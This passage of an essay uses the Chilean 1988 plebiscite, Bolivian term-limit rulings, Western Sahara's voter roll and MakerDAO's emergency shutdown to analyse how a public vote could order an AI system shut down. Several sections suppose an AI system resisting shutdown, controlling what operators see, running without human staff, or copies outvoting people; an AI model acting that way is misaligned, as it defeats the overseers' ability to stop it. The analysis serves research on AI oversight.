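At 7.30 p.m. Alberto Cardemil, the deputy interior minister, announced results from 79 tables, 0.36 per cent of the total, with Yes in the lead. The opposition had by then counted more than half a million votes and knew that No was winning. At nine it published its figures, and the committee released its own count from 735 tables, which was very close to the final result. An hour later Cardemil announced results from 677 tables, with Yes still ahead. Two fair samples of about 700 tables would rarely disagree about a lead that size, so somebody had probably picked the government's tables to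 show Yes winning. National television had refused to broadcast figures that favoured the opposition, and it now began showing repeats of American comedies.

According to LASA, some officials were planning to declare victory around midnight, call Yes supporters into central Santiago and withdraw the police and troops guarding it. If the two sides then clashed, the government could declare a state of siege and suspend the count. American intelligence had picked up similar plans before the vote. In *Oscars*, a commentary on declassified documents, Kornbluh (2013) reports that US officials warned the army, the ministries, the junta and Pinochet himself against cancelling or annulling the plebiscite.

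The people needed to carry out the plan refused. According to LASA, General Jorge Zincke, who commanded the Santiago garrison, would not withdraw the security forces. A CIA informant cited by Kornbluh credited the Carabineros, who refused an order to lift their cordon. General Fernando Matthei of the air force and General Rodolfo Stange of the Carabineros had also received the opposition's results, which reports from their own services confirmed. At about one in the morning, Matthei told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that No appeared to have won.

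The fullest account of the meeting that followed is *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency report marked as not finally evaluated. The government had cut the other junta members off from the official results early in the evening, so they had relied on the No campaign's figures. Matthei had spoken to the press to limit Pinochet's options. Pinochet was furious. He produced a document granting him extraordinary powers and talked of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused to sign, saying that Pinochet had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Stange and General Humberto Gordon, the army's own representative on the junta, also refused. Cardemil conceded at two o'clock.

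### How Morales ran again

Bolivia's 2009 constitution set a presidential term of five years and allowed one consecutive re-election. Morales had been president since 2006. The Plurinational Constitutional Tribunal, the country's highest court on constitutional questions, had already let him run in 2014, ruling that his first term did not count because it predated the constitution. To run again in 2019, he needed a constitutional amendment, which voters had to approve in a referendum. On 21 February 2016, 51.3 per cent voted No, a margin of about 136,000 votes on a turnout of 84 per cent.

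The No vote kept the two-term limit, so Morales was due to leave in January 2020. In November 2017 the tribunal set the limit aside. It found that re-election was a "human right", as the news site Centroamérica 360 later put it, and that the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty, overrode the constitution's limit. The legislature, where Morales's party held two-thirds of the seats, had selected the candidates for the tribunal. Cerqueira (2020), in *Is there a Human Right to Indefinitely Run for Reelection?*, objects that judges should not use a treaty to rewrite clauses that only a constitutional reform should change.

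Morales ran in October 2019. To avoid a second round, he needed at least 40 per cent of the vote and a lead of ten points. On election night, officials stopped publishing the preliminary count when his lead was below ten points. When they resumed the next day, it was above ten. The official result gave him 47.1 per cent against 36.5 for Carlos Mesa. Three weeks of protest followed. Police units mutinied, auditors from the Organization of American States reported serious irregularities, and the commander of the armed forces suggested that Morales resign, which he did on 10 November. People still dispute whether fraud changed the result and whether his removal was a coup. At least 33 people died in the crisis. His party won the next election, in 2020, with Luis Arce as its candidate.

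Courts rejected the legal argument for ignoring the referendum only after Morales had left office. In August 2021, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Unlimited Presidential Reelection Violates the Convention and the American Declaration* (2021) announced an advisory opinion that re-election is not a human right, with two judges dissenting. Colombia had asked for the opinion, but it removed the basis of the Bolivian ruling, as MercoPress' *IACH rules presidential reelection not a human right* (2021) pointed out. Bolivia's tribunal reversed itself in December 2023 and limited presidents to two terms, consecutive or not, according to the Bolivian newspaper El País' *El tribunal constitucional establece que la reelección indefinida no existe* (2023). It repeated this in November 2024, according to JURIST's *Bolivia court bars discontinuous presidential terms to end Morales' election bid*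 (2024). In May 2025 it again ruled out a third term in any circumstances, as El Potosí (2025) reported. The judges in the 2025 ruling cited the 2016 referendum as evidence of the people's will, according to the newspaper Correo del Sur.

### Why people resist only if others do

No higher authority can enforce a limit on a ruler's power. Political scientists call a limit self-enforcing if the ruler respects it out of self-interest, because breaking it would provoke more resistance than he could survive. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats resistance as a coordination problem among citizens. In his game, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups, of both or of neither. Each group then decides whether to accept this or challenge him. A group loses something by challenging him, and a challenge succeeds only if both groups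 join in.

The ruler's best move is to rob one group and leave the other alone, since the second has no immediate reason to take a risk for the first. He fails if the second group expects that it will get no help when he robs it later unless it helps now. Each group then defends the other out of self-interest, even if they dislike each other. But both must agree on what counts as a violation, or one will wait while the other fights.

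A simple example shows why expectations matter so much. Suppose a thousand officers, officials and organisers could resist a ruler who has lost a vote, and he falls if at least 400 of them do. The example leaves out the general benefit of his fall, because everybody gets it whether or not they took part, and one person's choice hardly affects the outcome. It includes only what each person gains or loses by resisting, such as good standing with the next government if the ruler falls, or prison if he doesn't.

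| | At least 400 resist | Fewer than 400 resist |
|---|---|---|
| You resist | 4 | −6 |
| You stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If $p$ is the chance that enough others resist, a person gains by resisting when

$$4p - 6(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.6.$$

Suppose that 700 of the thousand want the ruler gone, but each puts the chance that enough others will act at 30 per cent. Resisting is then worth −3 on average, so all 700 stay at home. If something raises their estimate to 80 per cent, resisting is worth 2 on average and all 700 act, even though their views of the ruler and the penalties for resisting are unchanged.

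The ruler can make a similar calculation, which shows why a vote is easier to enforce when he can leave on tolerable terms. If staying in power is worth 10 to him, leaving peacefully 3, and being thrown out −5, he does better to leave when he thinks resistance has more than a 47 per cent chance of succeeding. If leaving were worth nothing because he would be jailed, he would stay until he put that chance above 67 per cent.

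### What an election adds

If the threat of revolt can make a ruler hold elections and obey them, it could presumably make him govern well without elections. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2011) tries to explain what the elections are for. In the models, which Fearon (2006) set out in a working paper with the same title, a ruler receives a sum $v$ each year, shares part of it among $n$ citizens and keeps the rest. A citizen who protests loses $c$, and the ruler falls if enough citizens protest. A payoff next year is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff today, where $\delta$ is below one.

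Fearon starts with citizens who can all see the whole division. They can then hold the ruler to a bargain that gives citizen $i$ the amount $x_i$ each year, if two conditions hold:

$$\sum_i x_i \le \delta v, \qquad x_i \ge \frac{c(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

The first condition leaves the ruler enough each year to make staying in office worth more than taking everything once. With $v = 100$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the citizens together can get at most 90 a year, because a ruler who kept less than 10 would do better to take the whole 100 once and be thrown out. The second condition gives each citizen enough to make the bargain worth defending. If a protest costs 18, each citizen must get at least 2 a year from the bargain. Even when both conditions hold, there is another stable outcome in which the ruler takes everything and nobody protests, because nobody expects others to join them.

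In a large country, people see only what happens to them. Fearon shows that if small protests are invisible to everyone else, the ruler takes everything in any peaceful equilibrium. An election solves this because its date is public, so everyone notices if the ruler cancels it and knows that the others have noticed. The result also combines millions of private grievances into one number, so if the ruler loses and stays, all citizens see the same violation at the same moment.

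Elections also reduce the damage done by wrongly removing a ruler. Citizens often cannot tell bad government from bad luck, so without elections they have to rebel in every bad year to give a ruler a reason to govern well. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a well-governed year turns out well. In Fearon's model with a single citizen, the best average payoff is $v\alpha^2\delta - c(1-\alpha)$ without elections and $v\alpha^2\delta$ with them. If a rebellion lowers the citizen's payoff by $c = 200$ and one well-governed year in ten turns out badly, elections raise the average payoff by 20 a year. The citizen still votes out a ruler who governed well but was unlucky. In the terms used for AI systems, the vote makes each wrongful stop less destructive but does not change how many there are.

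All of this assumes that people believe the count, which is why parallel counts matter. In *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Marinov and Hyde (2014) argue that reputable foreign observers matter for the same reason, because they help citizens unite against real fraud and discredit losers who falsely claim it. Fearon cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers were assigned to polling stations nearly at random. The incumbent's share of the first-round vote was almost six percentage points lower where observers were present.

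### How well the theory fits the two cases

Chile fits the theory well in one respect. Before the vote, an officer who doubted Pinochet could not safely find out how many others did. By midnight Matthei had the opposition's count, confirmation from his own service, and good reason to think that Stange had seen the same figures. When he then spoke to the press, the whole country learned that a member of the junta accepted the result. In the example, an event of this kind moves $p$ from 30 per cent to 80. Leaving office was also tolerable for Pinochet because he kept command of the army.

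The vote was a weaker signal in Bolivia. With 48.7 per cent on the other side, fewer people were willing to resist and more would have defended the president. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can punish violations together only if they share a view of what counts as one, which some institution has to supply. Bolivia's tribunal was supposed to be that institution, but in 2017 it ruled the violation lawful, so people had conflicting answers about whether the president was breaking the rules. If that left opponents thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that enough others would join them, resisting was worth −1 and they stayed at home. The interrupted count in 2019 was a much more visible violation, and it brought people onto the streets within a day.

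The theory explains less well who resisted. In Fearon's models a crowd threatens the ruler, but on the night of the plebiscite the No campaign told its supporters to stay at home, and they did. A handful of commanders, who had power of their own, decided the matter. Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), argues that the 1980 constitution constrained the junta itself, and rejects the usual view that power was concentrated in Pinochet's hands. If Barros is right, Matthei was defending his own position as well as the voters' decision. He may also have had American warnings in mind. Weingast's game, which has a few organised groups, describes that night better than a model of a mass public does.

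Bolivia's tribunal returned to the referendum when Morales was out of office and fighting Arce, his former ally, for control of their party, so its later rulings are hard to explain as a delayed response to the vote. Sur's *La «ch'ampa guerra» del MAS boliviano* treats the 2023 ruling as an episode in that feud, and notes that the judges were not the ones who had sat in 2017. The ruling, which Morales called political, finally enforced the term limit, but it shows little about whether a court would enforce one against a president in power.

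Because the same payoffs can support both obedience and dictatorship, the theory can explain either result after the fact, but it would have been a poor guide to which one to expect. It is more useful as a checklist: will people learn the result from a source they trust, will they know that others have learned it, and will anybody with authority tell them that defying it is legal?

### What an AI system depends on

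Pinochet could not occupy Santiago by himself, and an AI system today cannot keep running without operators, electricity, cooling, chips and replacements for the chips that fail. As long as people control these things, an operator who receives a shutdown order is in much the same position as Matthei. Refusing to keep the system running may be safe if the grid company, the police and the other data centres refuse too, but ruinous for someone who refuses alone. The engineers in the winter example had the same problem. None of them knew which instruction the others would follow, but they would know from a certified vote.

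In the near future, the company or government that runs the system is the party most likely to defy such a vote. The theory then applies almost unchanged, because it is still a group of people who need others' cooperation.

If an AI system might resist shutdown, some of Chile's safeguards need adapting. The junta members learned the result through a channel that the government did not control. An AI system that handles a country's communications could be better able than Chilean television to control what operators see, so the count should reach them by a route that bypasses the system, on paper if necessary. The terms of exit also matter. Keeping command of the army reduced Pinochet's gain from holding on to power, roughly as the fixed reward for shutting down does for the AI in Soares and colleagues' model of a shutdown button. But an engineer would have to build that reward into the system,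 and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

The most important difference is probably the number of people whose cooperation the system needs. Seizing a capital takes thousands of soldiers, any of whom may hesitate, whereas a small night shift can run a large data centre. If three engineers are enough to keep the system going, the incumbent has only three people to bribe or replace. The same three could also stop the system without any vote, or demand favours for leaving it on. Similarly, in Fearon's model, the fewer people it takes to bring down a ruler, the more each of them can extract.

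If the system can run without people, using automated power stations, repair robots and robot guards, then $p$ in the payoff example is zero however many people resist, and resisting is always worth −6. A population that has given up every means of stopping the system cannot regain one by voting. The system could still learn from the vote what people want, but that helps only if it is corrigible. A vote would also make the order legitimate, and might help foreign governments or others who still have some hold over the system to act together.

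That loss would probably be gradual. Fearon observes that elected rulers often dismantle democracy in steps that are each too small to justify a revolt, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights called steady erosion the greatest danger now facing the region's democracies. Each control-room job that a company automates would look like an ordinary saving, and no single one would prompt a protest. One remedy is to set a rule in advance whose violation would be easy to see. For example, the rule could require that staff at every site be able to cut the power by hand, with a public test each year, since people would notice a cancelled test as readily as a cancelled election.

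### Continue until dismissed, or expire unless renewed

In both votes, the legal default was that the ruler would leave. Pinochet needed a Yes to stay beyond a further year, and Morales needed one to run again. Most machines have the opposite default and continue until somebody stops them. A collective procedure can adopt either default, and the choice matters whenever there might be no valid vote, whether because the trigger fails, a court suspends the ballot or the result is void.

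Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a valid vote takes place. If it does, voters reject a dangerous system 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 10 per cent of the time.

| | Dangerous system stops | Sound system stops |
|---|---|---|
| Continues until dismissed | 56% | 7% |
| Expires unless renewed | 86% | 37% |

Expiry stops many more dangerous systems, but it also causes many more wrongful stops. If a valid vote were certain, both rows would show 80 and 10 per cent, and the default would make no difference. The best way to reduce wrongful stops under expiry is therefore to make sure the vote happens.

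Expiry also gives the incumbent a reason to help hold the vote. The owner of a system that continues until dismissed gains from every delay, lost petition and cancelled ballot, but if the system's permission expires, the owner needs the vote more than the opponents do. Pinochet's supporters planned to use street violence to postpone the plebiscite indefinitely, which would have been pointless unless he could remain in office in the meantime. A fixed expiry date also provides Fearon's public signal, because everybody can see that the day has passed without a renewal. When a vote depends on a petition, the lack of a vote may only mean that too few people signed.

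One objection to expiry is that a clerical error could cut off a hospital. Chile's rules dealt with a similar problem by leaving time between the vote and the ruler's departure. Pinochet lost in October 1988 and left in March 1990, so the country had 17 months to elect a successor. A population could give an AI system that runs pensions a similar period to hand over its work. It could hardly allow that much time to a system that had begun cutting off electricity, so expiry also needs an emergency power to suspend.

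Bolivia shows how an expiry date can fail. Morales lost the vote to extend his time in office, but the tribunal then granted the extension. An unamendable clause might not have helped, because the judges left the text of the term limit unchanged and refused to apply it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights warned that presidents who stay in office for a long time get more chances to appoint members of the other branches. An AI company with a long public contract could gain similar influence over the agency that licenses it. People whom the operator neither appoints nor pays should therefore decide whether to extend a system's permission to run, and they should not be able to extend it after voters have refused. If the system ran on chips that need a keep-alive signal, a favorable ruling alone would not keep it running.

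## Western Sahara and a proposed global assembly: who may vote

In Chile and Bolivia, the two sides fought over the result but broadly agreed on who could vote. The sides in Western Sahara, a desert territory on Africa's Atlantic coast, never agreed on who could vote. The United Nations spent most of the 1990s drawing up a voter roll for a referendum that never took place.

### A referendum without a roll

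Spain ruled Western Sahara until 1976. Morocco then took control of most of it and fought the Polisario Front, an independence movement based in refugee camps across the Algerian border. Both sides accepted a UN plan for a ceasefire, which began on 6 September 1991, and a referendum in which the territory's people, the Sahrawis, would choose between independence and integration with Morocco.

Polisario wanted the voter roll to follow a census that Spain took in 1974, shortly before it left. Morocco wanted to add people with family or tribal ties to the territory who lived elsewhere, many of them in southern Morocco. The UN settled on five criteria, and an applicant had to meet only one. People qualified if the census had counted them, if they were members of a Saharan tribe living in the territory at the time but the census had missed them, or if they were a parent or child of someone in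 either group. They also qualified if their father was a Saharan born in the territory, or if they were members of a Saharan tribe who had lived there for six consecutive years, or twelve in total, before December 1974.

Few applicants had papers to prove any of this. A United Nations report (1994) says the two sides agreed on which tribal subgroups to start with and which sheikhs, or tribal leaders, would help identify applicants and decide whether they qualified. The two sides also handed out most of the application forms. *Keeping it Secret*, a Human Rights Watch report on the UN operation, pointed out that this gave Morocco a chance to leave out Sahrawis who seemed likely to vote for independence. A member of the UN's identification commission admitted that "There is no way of knowing who may have been excluded."

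The commission began identifying voters in August 1994, stopped in May 1996 and started again in December 1997, after direct talks between the sides. By then the main dispute was over three tribal groupings. According to the Moroccan news site Yabiladi, Polisario rejected the northern and southern coastal tribes, although the Spanish census had listed them. In a 1999 UN report, the secretary-general replied that excluding a whole group would be arbitrary, and that anyone who met a criterion was entitled to a place on the roll. The commission therefore examined these applicants one by one. The *History* published by MINURSO, the UN mission in the territory, gives the results.

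| Applicants | Examined | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other groups, 1994–98 | 147,249 | 84,251 | 57% |
| Three contested groupings, 1999 | 51,220 | 2,130 | 4% |

The commission published the first part of the list in July 1999. Within six weeks it had received 79,000 appeals, more than the number of people it had rejected. A second round of appeals opened in January 2000, and the sides could not agree on how to handle them. Examining the applicants had taken more than five years, including the break, and hearing the appeals could mean repeating much of that work. Kofi Annan, the secretary-general, also told the Security Council that the plan included no way to enforce the result if one side rejected it.

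The UN sought a political settlement instead. Marsai (2021) recounts in *Counting for Nothing* that the commission's files went to Geneva. In October 2025 the Security Council renewed the mission's mandate again. The campaigning website No te olvides del Sahara Occidental complained in *The UN renews MINURSO without endorsing Morocco's autonomy plan* (2025) that the resolution mentioned self-determination only within talks based on Morocco's own autonomy proposal.

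### Why each side cared about the roll

Nobody knows how the Sahrawis would have voted, but a hypothetical split shows how the choice of voters could have decided the result. Suppose the 84,251 people on the first list favoured independence by 60 to 40 per cent, a lead of about 16,850 votes. If the commission had also accepted all 51,220 applicants from the contested groupings, integration would have won if at least about two-thirds of them had supported it. With only 2,130 of them on the roll, independence would have won even if all 2,130 had voted for integration.

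More generally, suppose $n$ accepted electors favour one side by a share $q$, and $m$ disputed applicants favour the other by a share $s$. If everyone votes, adding the disputed applicants reverses the result when

$$m(2s-1) > n(2q-1)$$

Each side in Western Sahara thought it could guess $s$ for a given tribe or refugee camp, so arguments about where someone's father was born were also arguments about who would win. It helps to fix the roll before anyone can make such guesses. People can agree on an electorate for an AI system more easily before the system has harmed a particular group, for example by cutting power to a district, and more easily still if they use a roll that officials already keep for other elections.

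Morocco benefited from delay because it kept most of the territory for as long as there was no vote. The owner of an AI system that keeps running until dismissed would benefit in the same way. One remedy for endless appeals is to let people whose eligibility is disputed cast provisional ballots, which officials set aside and examine only if there are enough of them to change the result. In the example above, nobody would have had to rule on the last 2,130 people. Disputed rolls cause a different problem when the rules require a minimum turnout, which a later section covers.

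### The boundary problem

Someone has to decide who may vote before a vote can be held. If that decision is itself put to a vote, someone must first decide who votes on it, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, treats it as a question that comes before any democratic procedure. Most countries never face it because they inherited their borders and citizens from history, often from wars, but an AI system that operates worldwide has no inherited electorate.

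Suppose an American company runs an AI system from American data centres. A billion people use it, and in sixty countries it also screens loan applications and trades electricity. After a serious incident, some people want to shut it down everywhere.

The simplest answer is to let the citizens of the developer's state decide, since their courts and police can enforce the order. Americans might well be willing to use that power. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. But Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, and people elsewhere may disagree with them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore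 expects a worldwide consultation to show that people in the West emphasise privacy and precaution, while people in Africa and India are more interested in development and control of data. The choice of who is on the electoral roll could therefore decide the result, as in Western Sahara.

An electorate of users would cross borders. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, as Landemore notes. However, the company would keep the roll, and could lengthen it by giving away accounts. Someone whom the system has refused a loan may never have had an account at all, while the people who rely on it most would have the strongest reason to keep it running. (MakerDAO, a financial system that a later section describes, gave the vote to holders of its tokens, so influence could be bought outright.)

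Many theorists would instead give a say to everyone the decision affects. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute this principle's appeal to its simplicity. Applying it is harder. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it covers people whose interests a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. The "actually" reading is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. A shutdown would affect a factory in Peru if it raised the price of electricity there, but nobody drawing up the electoral roll can know whether it will. Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everybody on earth.

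*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but objects that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries, its original purpose. It also asks why people with unequal interests should have equal votes. If the two dark districts in the winter example held 5 per cent of the electors and each of their votes counted three times, they would have about 14 per cent of the total vote. But somebody would have to measure how badly each district had suffered, and the dispute over who may vote would become a dispute over how much each vote should count.

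A narrower principle gives the vote to everyone subject to a system's decisions, such as the pensioners it pays and the applicants it screens. This fits a national public service well. The electorate would be the country's adult residents, including foreigners, since the system can cut off their electricity too. Goodin points out that such a rule also extends beyond borders, because states make laws that bind foreigners abroad, who have no part in making them.

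It seems reasonable to let the residents of each of the sixty countries vote on whether the worldwide system may operate there. Each government could enforce the result against local customers and electricity markets. But votes in the other fifty-nine countries could not stop the copy that runs in America, and might not be enough if that copy is the danger.

### Children, future people and copies

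About three in ten people are under 18. They are as subject to an AI system as their parents are, and they will live with the result of a vote for longer. Some countries let people vote at 16, and some theorists would give parents extra votes to cast for their children. Those extra votes would change the result if parents as a group were more cautious than other people or more dependent on the system, so this rule too needs to be settled in advance.

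People who do not yet exist cannot vote. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that this is no objection to the all-affected principle, because present decisions cannot affect people who will live several generations from now. Claims of this sort draw on a well-known puzzle. A large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist, and none of them can say that they would have been better off otherwise. Even someone who accepts this should worry about the children born next year. If permission for the system expires and has to be renewed, those children can vote on it later, as long as the system can still be stopped by then.

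No country lets AI systems vote, and it is an open question whether any of them has interests to protect. If some did, the usual rules would be hard to apply. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds "with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". Their claims could be this strong partly because mass production could create so many of them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that current human norms will not always suit a setting so different from today's.

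One person, one vote would be hard to apply to AI systems that can be copied. Suppose ten million people vote and a shutdown order passes by 5.2 million to 4.8 million. If each running copy of the system also had a vote, 400,001 copies would be enough to defeat the order, and the company could start them the day before. *Ideas wanted*, a post on LessWrong, asked how democracy could survive among "ems", human minds running as software that anyone can duplicate. One reply warned that society would have to either restrict copying severely or deny votes to a huge majority of copies.

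Another option is to make all copies of one original share a single vote. Copying would then bring no extra votes, but copies that have lived separately for ten years may no longer agree. The rule would also give developers a reason to train thousands of slightly different models and call each one an original. A cut-off date would help by limiting the vote to minds that existed several years before it.

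The danger in letting an AI system vote on its own dismissal is the number of votes that it or its owner could manufacture. A single vote does no harm. Pinochet was an elector in 1988, in the plebiscite on his own rule, and his was one ballot among seven million. Even without a vote, a system that did have interests could have a lawyer put its case to the electors, and if the company kept its weights, as the House bill requires, somebody could restart it later.

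### Proving that a voter is a person

Copies could also end up voting through fraud. An online ballot has to establish that each voter is human, is entitled to vote and has not already voted, and it should do so without revealing how anyone voted. An email address or a chatbot account proves none of these things. A video call used to be decent evidence that a voter was human, but AI systems can now imitate faces and voices.

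Government identity documents work where the government is honest and everyone has them. Otherwise, witnesses can vouch for voters, as the sheikhs did, although they may favor one side in the dispute. Biometrics are another option. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises so that each person can obtain only one digital identity. This prevents duplicates, but it does not stop people from selling their identity or handing it to an AI agent. There would also be a conflict of interest if the head of an AI company helped compile the voter roll for a vote on that company's product.

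For a national vote, it is probably still best for people to go to a polling station where officials have a list of voters. No such list exists for all humanity, and checking eight billion people to the standard the UN attempted in Western Sahara is infeasible. If voters are chosen by lot, only a few hundred people need to be checked in person.

### An assembly to represent humanity

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) begins by noting that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both just said the industry should pace itself, yet that neither company could safely slow down alone, and neither could the United States or China.

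They compare this to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. The officers in Santiago were in a similar position on the night of the plebiscite. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 3. With one other hunter, waiting is the better choice if there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the other will wait too. With five others who decide independently, each has to be about 79 per cent likely to wait.

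On this view, the hunters need assurance, which Landemore and Tang say takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Outside evaluators could check whether a laboratory is keeping to the agreed pace, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the laboratories engage and who apply the laboratories' own definitions of risk. An assembly independent of both companies and governments could be the witness.

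This depends on the game being a stag hunt. If a government would rather win the race than share a safe slowdown, it will defect even when it is sure that its rival would not. Hendrix quotes President Trump, who rejected calls for a slowdown in September, as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and a witness can't help much when a government believes that.

In August, Landemore had described how to build up to such an assembly. AI models would first consult people worldwide and draft a statement of what AI should do and never do. People would then debate the draft online in small groups, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a UN-convened global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. This is a plan for writing principles, which is a different task from ordering a particular system to stop.

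The closest precedent is the Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed the climate crisis. Its organisers picked 100 places at random, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen, and local organisations recruited candidates near each one. A second lottery then chose 100 members so that the group resembled the world's population in age, sex, education and other respects. Drawing places first meant the organisers did not need a list of everyone in the world. The members met online and issued a declaration around the time of the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had promised to act on it. An assembly on AI could choose its members in much the same way. Landemore would give it a stronger sponsor and far more preparation, and would have it revise a text that many people had already discussed.

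### Objections to the assembly

In an assembly of 100 people, each seat would represent about 82 million people, so Bolivia could expect a member in roughly one assembly out of seven. If 55 per cent of humanity would vote to stop a system after hearing the evidence, a random assembly of 100 would fail to produce a majority for stopping it about 18 per cent of the time, while an assembly of 1,000 would fail less than once in a thousand. Real assemblies are less accurate than random samples because some of the people invited decline.

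Larger consultations can make up for part of this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how AI tools sorted the views of more than 100,000 people for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Landemore mentions that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries, but all of them used its model Claude, so the exercise had the weaknesses of any electorate of users. Landemore also concedes that the models that write the summaries are not neutral, citing an Economist investigation that found their values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. For a shutdown vote, the obvious precaution is to avoid summarising views with the system being voted on or anything else its developer makes.

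The lack of enforcement is a harder problem. Landemore expects the result to bind as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and states that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to chips. Landemore admits that many of the declaration's signatories violate it daily. Moral weight that builds slowly has some value for principles that should last for decades, but it is little use when a system has to be stopped this month. Like Chile's count, the assembly could still help by giving operators and governments one public answer to act on. It would be a weaker signal, because seven million Chileans had voted themselves, while most people would know of the assembly only from the news, if at all.

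The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on random selection and deliberation, and favours studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This seems right about what happens after the vote, because the assembly disbands and it takes a party, a union or a campaign group to notice if the company quietly switches the system back on six months later.

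The organisers also have power because they choose the experts and write the briefing. A company that runs a public forum, as Meta did on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, can keep awkward questions off the programme. The usual remedy is to let each side name some of the experts, publish everything the members read and let members call their own witnesses. That would make bias easier to spot, though somebody still has to decide what the sides are. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that a process started by tech companies does not end up belonging to them.

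An assembly may also be the wrong body to judge an emergency. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies lack the speed and expertise to diagnose technical incidents, but are very good at deciding how much risk a society is willing to bear. Xiyue cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals. This suggests that an assembly could decide before an emergency how many deaths or hours without power should force a shutdown vote, and engineers could report when a system has reached that threshold.

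### Whether voters should decide at all

Some people would keep such decisions away from voters altogether. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* on the conservative site Townhall, attributes this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in connection with an interview on CBS's 60 Minutes. Amodei's interview with Anderson Cooper aired in November 2025, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*. The attribution looks doubtful, because CBS News' article about the interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, contains no such statement and quotes Amodei as "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions.

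In November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI needs to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". He was responding to a report that some people at Anthropic wanted humanity to hand over some decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replied that nobody had voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would, given the chance. The American polls give Lovely some support, although wanting AI to slow down is a much weaker position than wanting to ban it.

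Amodei's phrase does not commit him to referendums, since an act of Congress is also a democratic process. The stronger argument against a popular vote is that elected representatives have the time and staff to study a system before deciding whether to stop it. But leaving the decision to representatives does not solve the boundary problem. Members of Congress answer to Americans, so a family in Lagos whose loan application the system rejected has no more say over Congress than over Anthropic.

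## MakerDAO's emergency shutdown: how many votes should be enough

After agreeing on who may vote, people must decide how many votes stop the system. MakerDAO, a lending system that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, gave its voters an emergency stop in 2019 and wrote the required number of votes into the code. A blockchain is a shared record kept in identical copies on thousands of computers, so nobody can quietly alter it or the programs stored on it. MakerDAO uses token voting, in which each unit of a tradable digital asset carries one vote, so anyone with money can buy more votes.

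### A stop that destroys the votes

MakerDAO lent out Dai, a digital currency that should trade at one dollar. Borrowers locked up other assets, such as Ethereum's own currency, as collateral worth more than the loan. Holders of a second token, MKR, voted on the rules, and just under a million MKR existed. An ordinary vote could also close the system, but a group that was losing ordinary votes had a separate route, the Emergency Shutdown Module. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, the documentation kept by MakerDAO's successor, and an early explanation by MakerDAO describe how it worked:

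1. MKR holders deposited tokens in the module, which destroyed them. Depositors lost their tokens for good, even if the shutdown never happened.
2. Once deposits reached a fixed number, anyone at all could start the shutdown with one command.
3. The software stopped making loans and recorded the current price of every kind of collateral.
4. Borrowers could at once withdraw any collateral beyond what they owed. Dai holders had to wait, probably for about two days, while unfinished auctions ended.
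5. Each Dai holder could then swap Dai for a share of the remaining collateral, worth about a dollar per Dai. A surplus would make it a little more and a deficit a little less.

Afterwards, MKR holders could move to a fresh copy of the software. They could also issue new tokens to repay the people who had destroyed theirs, but nothing obliged them to.

The module had two purposes: to stop thieves from exploiting a serious bug, and to stop a malicious majority of MKR holders from voting themselves the collateral. The threshold had to be well below half so that a minority could stop such a majority. A low threshold was acceptable because a wrongful shutdown did limited damage. Everyone got roughly what they were owed, and the system could reopen. A wrongful shutdown of a hospital's scheduling system could not be settled by paying people what they were owed.

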